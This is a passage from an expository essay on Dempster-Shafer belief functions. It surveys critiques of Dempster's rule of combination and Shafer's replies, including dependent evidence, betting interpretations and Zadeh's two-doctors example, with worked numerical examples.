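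Shafer's later condition identifies the fault but is hard to apply in advance. He wanted to define "no systematic bias" more precisely, but the only obvious way he saw was to give probabilities for how someone chose the information. That would bring back the protocol whose absence had created the problem. He thought that without evidence about how the guard chooses, Art has no good Bayesian argument either.

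### Do the conditions justify the rule?

In 1991 Frans Voorbraak used Shafer's coded messages to argue that meeting the stated requirements does not guarantee that the rule is valid. One of his examples has the same structure and numbers as the murder case above. Peter and Mary each receive half of one message's belief to themselves and share half of the other's, while John receives only shared belief. The rule still gives all three 1/3, which Voorbraak found counterintuitive.

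Suppose Betty always reports whether the killer is Peter, and Jane always reports whether it is Mary. Then, whoever the killer is, Sally had an even chance of sending each of the coded messages we received. The messages favour nobody, so it is reasonable that John does no worse than the others. But they also replace complete ignorance with a definite 1/3 for each suspect, which is harder to defend. If Mary were the killer in most cases that produced these two messages, 1/3 would be far too low for her, even though Sally drew the codes independently and neither Betty nor Jane knew them.

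On Shafer's account, the answer is that no such series of cases exists. Betty's next message will be about something else, and over all her messages the codes keep their known frequencies. This is convincing or not depending on whether we want a degree of belief that suits these particular messages or one that suits a long run of unrelated messages. His conditions guarantee only the long-run kind, and only before any rescaling.

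Nic Wilson defended Dempster's rule by judging independence after hearing the testimony. Suppose Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9, and Sally, who is reliable with probability 0.8, contradict each other about the car. If we learned that Sally was unreliable, we would return to 0.9 for Betty, and if we learned that Betty was unreliable, we would return to 0.8 for Sally. Then it is nine times as probable that only Betty is reliable as that neither is, and four times as probable that only Sally is. Since they cannot both be reliable, the probabilities are 9/14 for only Betty, 4/14 for only Sally and 1/14 for neither, which are the values Dempster's rule gives. In 1993 Wilson published a more general result, in which two fairly simple assumptions about combination determine the rule.

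Shafer agreed that these later judgements hold in his own model, but preferred to start from a single judgement of independence made before the testimony. Without a protocol, he thought, people can find opposite judgements of conditional independence equally plausible. A critic could add that if Betty reports something very unlikely, we may doubt her more even after learning that Sally is unreliable, in which case Wilson's starting point is false.

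Enrique Ruspini of SRI tried to keep everything within ordinary probability. His 1987 paper, *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning*, derived a generalized form of the rule from explicit independence assumptions. In the car example, these require "Betty is reliable and says a limb fell" to be independent of "Sally is reliable and says a limb fell". Let r be the probability that a limb fell, and suppose that reliable friends always report the truth and that their reliability has nothing to do with the limb. The two events then have probabilities 0.9r and 0.8r, and their joint probability is 0.72r. Independence would require 0.72r², so it fails unless r is 0 or 1. Shafer noticed the same tension, since both events are correlated with the fall of a limb, but he concluded that r should be left out of the model because he had no evidence for it.

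In *Make evidence theory probabilistic again*, Xu, Yang and Wang (2025) gave a new proof that Dempster's rule is inherently probabilistic and extends Bayes' rule. This fits the coded-message derivation, which combines evidence using only ordinary probability. The proof does not help an auditor or an engineer decide whether two actual reports are independent.

### What to do with dependent evidence

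Seidenfeld had asked how to reformulate evidence that turns out to be dependent. Shafer's answer, in the 1984 paper *The problem of dependent evidence* (2016), was to re-sort it. To illustrate with an example that is not from the paper, suppose Betty and Sally both saw the car through the same window at dusk. The view was good enough with probability 0.9, and each looked carefully with probability 0.9, so each is reliable with probability 0.81.

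If we treat Betty's and Sally's reports as independent, belief that a limb fell is 1 − 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.964. This is too high, because a bad view would have misled them both. Re-sorting replaces the two reports with three independent questions, which are whether the view was good, whether Betty was careful and whether Sally was careful. If the view was good and at least one of them was careful, their testimony establishes that a limb fell, so the belief is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.891.

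Thierry Denœux's cautious rule replaces Dempster's rule without changing the evidence being combined. When two simple support functions favour the same claim, Dempster's rule adds their weights of evidence, while the cautious rule keeps only the larger weight. Suppose Betty's report gives a claim support of 0.9, and someone then forwards us the same report. Dempster's rule raises belief to 0.99, but the cautious rule leaves it at 0.9. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, a 2003 conference paper, also protects against repetition. It considers the ways the sources might depend on each other and, where independence is doubtful, recommends the least specific combination that minimizes conflict.

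The cautious rule is useful when nobody knows how the sources overlap, but it ignores some of the evidence when they overlap only in part. In the window case it gives 0.81, as though Sally's report added nothing to Betty's. Even when two friends are independent, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it gives 0.9, while Dempster's rule gives 0.98.

It also cannot help with Seidenfeld's two instruments, because neither list of errors has any weight of evidence to keep. Re-sorting can help, because if we pair each error from the first instrument with the matching error from the second, the pairs are independent of one another and each carries some information about the correlation. But we know to pair them only because we already have a probability model of how the errors arise, which is what Seidenfeld said the Bayesian had and Shafer lacked.

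## What a degree of belief means, and what to do with conflicting evidence

Seidenfeld asked when two degrees of belief may be combined, while other critics asked what a single degree of belief means. In Shafer's 1992 version of the story, Betty reports that a whole tree fell on his car. Her report again justifies a degree of belief of 0.9 that a tree fell and 0 that none did.

### Four readings of 0.9

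Bayesians think that these two numbers cannot both be a rational person's degrees of belief. In Bruno de Finetti's version of the argument, a person's probability for an event is the price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone with prices of 0.9 and 0 would sell a ticket on the tree having fallen for 90 cents and give away a ticket on its not having fallen. One of the tickets must pay $1, so the seller is sure to lose 10 cents. John Pratt, who had called attempts to justify departures from Bayesian theory a waste of time, applied the same standard to choices. He held that rational people rank actions by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and that anyone whose preferences do not fit such a ranking is incoherent.

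Peter Williams, in a review of the 1976 book, and later Peter Walley avoided the sure loss by letting people refuse to sell. On their reading, a cautious person would pay at most 0.9 for the ticket on the tree and nothing for the other. This treats 0.9 as a lower probability across a set of distributions.

Such sets can express things that belief functions cannot. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, gives the example of three events, exactly one of which must happen, when we know only that none has a probability above 1/2. Each pair of events then has a lower probability of 1/2, and each single event has a lower probability of 0. A belief function with these lower probabilities would have to put mass 1/2 on each of the three pairs, for a total of 3/2, but masses must sum to 1.

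Pearl reads 0.9 as the probability that the evidence proves that a tree fell. Betty's statement proves this if she is reliable and proves nothing if she is not. He thinks this gives the number a clear meaning, but asks why anyone would want it instead of the probability that a tree fell. An engineer testing a circuit usually wants to know the probability that a part is faulty, not the probability that the evidence rules out every other explanation.

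In his most awkward example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter will toss a fair coin and guess ham on heads and turkey on tails. Neither heads nor tails guarantees a correct guess, so Paul's degree of belief that he will win is 0. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, his belief rises to 1/2, because heads would now guarantee a win. Learning that it is turkey would also raise his belief to 1/2, because tails would then guarantee a win. If Paul valued his prospects by his degree of belief in winning, he would pay to learn which sandwich Mary made, even though he already knows that either answer would raise his belief to 1/2.

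Shafer replied that this pattern looks odd only if we know beforehand that we will learn either a certain fact or its denial, and usually we do not know that. Paul does know it, and Shafer suggested that in such cases conditioning may be unjustified. This defends the theory by giving up its use on a very simple problem.

Smets wanted belief functions that did not depend on any underlying probability. In his transferable belief model, probabilities appear only when someone has to act. The person then divides each uncommitted portion of belief equally, so the 0.1 left over from Betty's report becomes 0.05 for each side, and her claim about the tree gets a probability of 0.95. Shafer objected that people need examples to compare real evidence with, and that Smets himself used known frequencies as such examples. He also thought that dividing the remainder equally assumes knowledge that nobody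 has.

In his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl answers Smets about a case with three potential killers. Each independently chooses a gun with probability 0.2 or a knife with probability 0.8, and nobody knows how one of the three will be selected to kill. The degree of belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, because a gun is certain only if all three choose one. Smets defended this figure by imagining someone who likes knives and selects the killer after seeing the weapons. Pearl replied that if we know the killer is selected first, the answer should be 0.2, and he challenged Smets to show that his model could use this information.

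### Shafer's constructive answer

Shafer's reply to all four positions is that people construct degrees of belief by comparing their evidence with simpler cases. In *Constructive Probability*, his 1981 answer to Williams, he proposed dividing complicated evidence into components, judging each one, and combining the judgements by formal rules. A Bayesian compares the evidence with a game of chance whose probabilities are known. Someone using belief functions compares it with a witness of known reliability or a randomly coded message. Williams and Walley need a third kind of canonical example, in which the probabilities are known only to lie within a set. Shafer therefore regarded theirs as a different theory rather than a better account of his own.

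He also found their reading incomplete. If Betty announces the most she will pay for each ticket, we still do not know what evidence led her to those prices, so we cannot tell whether our evidence resembles hers. The prices also do not determine how to combine evidence. Walley recommended conditioning every distribution in the set, which gives a different result from Dempster's rule. For the three prisoners, Walley's method gives Art a probability of dying anywhere from 0 to 1/2, whereas Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2.

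Shafer questioned de Finetti's view that a person should have one price for both buying and selling. He saw nothing incoherent in wanting a gap between the two, in refusing to gamble, or in gambling only with people who know no more than oneself. The older theory of probability used a single price because it would break even in the long run, but de Finetti kept the single price without appealing to the long run.

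Pratt's remark was a response to *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986), which describes an expected-utility analysis as merely an argument, which may or may not be convincing, that compares someone's decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. When Amos Tversky asked whether belief functions were meant to describe how people reason or how they should reason, Shafer said neither, and he said the same of Bayesian theory. He later compared belief functions to one more medicine in the pharmacy that a decision analyst might prescribe and that might not work.

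This is a good answer to Pratt, who assumed the standard that Shafer was disputing, but it is less helpful against Pearl. Shafer can agree that ordinary probability suits the sandwich problem better and keep belief functions for other problems, but then people need a way to tell beforehand which problems those are. Shafer wrote that "the proof was always in the pudding," but an auditor or a doctor may have to act before seeing the results.

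### Whether the tree has a probability

Mathematically, Shafer's belief function gives lower bounds for a set of probability distributions, all those in which the probability that a tree fell on his car is at least 0.9. Shafer denied that this set means anything. His 0.9 came from experience with witnesses like Betty, 90% of whom had been reliable. They had told him about many things, but never that a tree had fallen on his car. Only Betty's statement connects her reliability with the tree.

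To treat 0.9 as a lower bound, Shafer would have to imagine a long series of witnesses who all report fallen trees and are right with some unknown frequency of at least 0.9, and he had no evidence about such a series. "There is no P(A)," he wrote, meaning that there is no further probability for 0.9 to bound. He was uneasy for a similar reason with Pearl's reading, in which 0.9 is the probability of proving that a tree fell. That sounds as though listening to such witnesses would prove that a tree fell 90% of the time, but most of them will be talking about something else.

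Pearl replied that the question is whether Betty's actual statement, together with an assumption about her reliability, proves that a tree fell. He said we can calculate the probability that it does from the probability that she is reliable, without observing a series of similar reports. This seems right, and it shows that Shafer's objection to the phrase "probability of provability" was mostly a worry about how people would misread it.

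It does not give a probability for the tree. For that, Pearl relied on what he called model completion. He argued that just as we assume an object has a mass even if we haven't weighed it, we should assume the tree has a probability and find a reasonable way to fill it in.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that trees fall on one car in 10,000 over the relevant period, that reliable witnesses always report the truth, and that unreliable ones claim a tree has fallen one time in 1,000 whether or not it has. Given Betty's report, the probability that a tree fell is

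0.0001 × 0.9001 / (0.0001 × 0.9001 + 0.9999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.47

This is well below 0.9, so Shafer was right not to read 0.9 as a safe lower bound on what a better-informed person would believe. But the example also supports Pearl's view, because an insurance company could count fallen trees, and anyone who knew its figure would want to use it. Combining the one-in-10,000 figure with Betty's report by Dempster's rule gives a degree of belief of only about 0.001. A Bayesian would reach the same answer by assuming that unreliable witnesses always say a tree has fallen. So once we have evidence about how often trees fall, we also need a judgement about what unreliable witnesses would say, which Shafer had hoped to do without.

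Pearl also argued that refusing to fill gaps wastes information. He imagined Art asking 1,000 guards, none of whom knows about the others, to name a prisoner who will go free. If they all name Carl, Art should suspect that they could not name Bob because Bob will die. Even with ten guards, if each would choose evenly between Bob and Carl when free to name either, ten answers of "Carl" reduce Art's probability of dying to 1/1,025. Conditioning by Dempster's rule only on the fact that Carl will be released gives 1/2, however many guards there are.

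Shafer had already excluded the prisoners example by distinguishing permanent links between the evidence and the answer from links that rest on a single statement. Pearl found this distinction hard to define. He pointed out that even in Betty's case, "unreliable" is compatible with a fallen tree whatever she says. He invited Shafer to supply a precise test that would exclude the prisoners example and still allow practical uses of the theory.

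### Odds that nobody can beat

Shafer's later work on betting gave him a more exact account of what he was asking people to judge. *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer 2010; printed in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* in 2011) starts from the French mathematician Jean Ville's idea that we test probabilities by betting against them. If an event has probability 1/1,000, a ticket on it costs a thousandth of what it pays, so anyone who bought one and saw the event happen would have multiplied their money by 1,000. To believe the probabilities is to hold that no betting strategy will multiply the capital it risks by a large factor. In 2016 Shafer used this principle to explain that to "continue to believe" a probability after seeing the evidence is to judge that an opponent using a simple strategy still could not beat the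 odds.

This is a weaker commitment than de Finetti's, since Shafer does not have to offer bets to everyone. It also gives a reason for changing probabilities when new information arrives. If B has probability 0.5 and A and B together have probability 0.2, the new price for A on learning B is 0.4. An opponent who plans to buy a ticket on A at that price could get the same result at the start, at no net cost, by buying a ticket on "A and B" for 0.2 and selling four tenths of a ticket on B for 0.2. Either way, the opponent gains 0.6 if both events happen, loses 0.4 if only B does, and otherwise breaks even. The new price therefore gives the opponent no new way to win. But the substitution fails if the opponent learns something else along with B and uses it to decide how much to bet, so we have to judge that nothing else we learned would help the opponent.

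For Betty, the corresponding judgement is that hearing what she said does not help anyone beat 0.9 as the probability that she is reliable. A tree fell if she is reliable, and may have fallen even if she is not. Someone who sells tickets on the tree for 0.9 will therefore do no better than someone who sells tickets on her reliability at the same price, and should not get rich. But a buyer might get rich. If every such claim turned out to be true, a buyer who staked everything each time would have 100 times as much money after 44 claims. The 2010 paper describes the guarantee as covering a strategy that buys at the degree of belief, but the argument supports it only for a strategy that sells.

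To use Dempster's rule, we must also judge that knowing whether Betty is reliable would not help an opponent bet on Sally's reliability, and that hearing both reports would not help except by ruling out contradictory combinations. Shafer admits that it is easy to invent examples in which these judgements are clearly wrong, and he says existing applications would benefit from a systematic check of them. He also has to place Betty's report in a long run of similar judgements, because a single bet at 0.9 cannot multiply anyone's money by much. The betting account clarifies the old requirement of independence, but it gives no way to determine when real evidence meets it.

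Shafer claimed that only Ville's way of betting both suits belief functions and justifies Dempster's rule for combining them. Kerkvliet and Meester (2015), in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions*, accept belief functions and give them a betting interpretation, but reject Dempster's rule in favor of their own versions of conditioning and independence. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) takes a degree of belief to be the most that someone would pay for a ticket, much as Williams did, and also develops the theory without the rule. A person can therefore keep Shafer's degrees of belief and read them as offers to bet, but these two papers do so without Dempster's rule, the part of his theory that critics attacked most.

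### Choosing without a full set of utilities

Bayesians connect belief with action through utilities, and Shafer had to say what would replace them. In "Constructive decision theory", written in 1982 and first published in the 2016 issue, he argued that people's values are as limited in detail as their beliefs. Someone who assigns a utility to owning a new car is also guessing whether they will keep their licence and stay healthy enough to drive. A more detailed description of the future would involve more guesses, and the new utility might not match the old one. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility its best-known axioms, had called this the problem of small worlds.

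Shafer's solution was to start from goals. A goal is something that a person decides to value whatever else happens, such as having a reliable way to get to work. It corresponds to a set of answers in the frame of discernment, so a belief function can measure how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a given action will achieve it. We can then score actions against our goals without working out every further consequence. Smets, by contrast, had to turn belief functions into probabilities before anyone could choose an action.

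How well this answers Pearl depends on how the degrees of belief are scored. Before Paul hears about the sandwich, his degrees of belief in winning and in losing are both 0, and afterwards both are 1/2. If his score were his degree of belief in winning minus his degree of belief in losing, it would be 0 both times, and he would have no reason to pay for the answer. Scoring this way would not help Art, whose score would fall from 1/3 to 0 whichever prisoner the guard named, because his degree of belief in surviving falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

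### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, devised the best-known objection to normalization. Two doctors examine a patient who has one of three diseases, A, B or C. One doctor gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01. The other gives C 0.99 and B 0.01. Only B has some probability from both doctors, and Dempster's rule multiplies the two values to get 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the remaining 0.9999 as contradictory and rescales, so B, which both doctors thought very unlikely, becomes certain. The final belief function is the same as if both doctors had been sure of B, so it doesn't show that they disagreed.

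If we take the doctors literally, the answer is correct, because one has ruled out C and the other has ruled out A, leaving only B. A Bayesian who gave the three diseases equal prior probabilities and used the doctors' figures as likelihoods would also conclude that B is certain. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer Bayesian conditioning, but it is a serious warning to anyone who puts experts' numbers into Dempster's rule.

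The usual remedy is to discount each doctor's figures before combining them, by 10% if we think each doctor has a 10% chance of being unreliable. Another remedy follows from Shafer's 1992 reply to Smets, although he was not discussing Zadeh there. Smets had preferred to skip normalization, partly because the true answer might be missing from the list. Shafer answered that we choose what the list covers when we set up the frame. If we include an answer D, "some other disease", that none of the evidence counts against, no combination is contradictory and no rescaling is needed. The doctors' masses then go to "A or D", "B or D" and "C or D".

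| Treatment | Belief in A | Belief in B | Belief in C | Belief in D | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule as it stands | 0 | 1 | 0 | not listed | 0 |
| Discount each doctor by 0.01% | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.330 | not listed | under 0.001 |
| Discount each doctor by 1% | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.490 | not listed | 0.005 |
| Discount each doctor by 10% | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.469 | not listed | 0.053 |
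| Add D, with no discounting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Discounting gives a sensible result, in which A and C are equally well supported and B is unlikely. Anyone who discounts accepts that the original figures misstated the evidence, because neither doctor was justified in ruling out a disease completely. Discounting also requires a discount rate, which Zadeh's story does not give. The exact rate hardly matters between 1% and 10%, but someone still has to decide to discount, and nothing in the rule indicates that they should.

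Adding D is a much bigger concession. It allows for the possibility that the original list was incomplete, which is reasonable, but it also changes what each doctor's evidence means. A doctor who had given A a degree of belief of 0.99 now supports only "A or D", so the degree of belief in A alone is 0, even if both doctors favoured A. Because no evidence counts against D, it belongs to every set that carries mass, and no other answer can have a positive degree of belief. Adding D therefore avoids normalization by preventing the doctors from supporting any diagnosis on the original list.

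Shafer set no fixed limit beyond which evidence conflicts too much to be combined. He measured conflict by the logarithm of 1/(1 − k), where k is the mass that Dempster's rule discards. For Zadeh's doctors, 1/(1 − k) is 10,000. He agreed with Nic Wilson that very high conflict is a sign of trouble, but expected conflict to grow as evidence accumulates. If fourteen items of evidence each doubled 1/(1 − k), it would pass 10,000 without any single conflict as large as the doctors'.

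His betting principle gives a better warning, though the 2010 paper does not apply it to this example. Suppose that, before anyone compares the reports, an opponent pays 0.0001 for a ticket that pays 1 if both reports point to B. If the list of diseases is complete and the doctors' exclusions are sound, the ticket has to pay, and the opponent's money grows 10,000 times. This gives us reason to doubt the doctors' figures or their independence before we rescale anything. The warning has full force only if the opponent chose the bet before seeing the reports, since anyone can find a winning ticket afterward.
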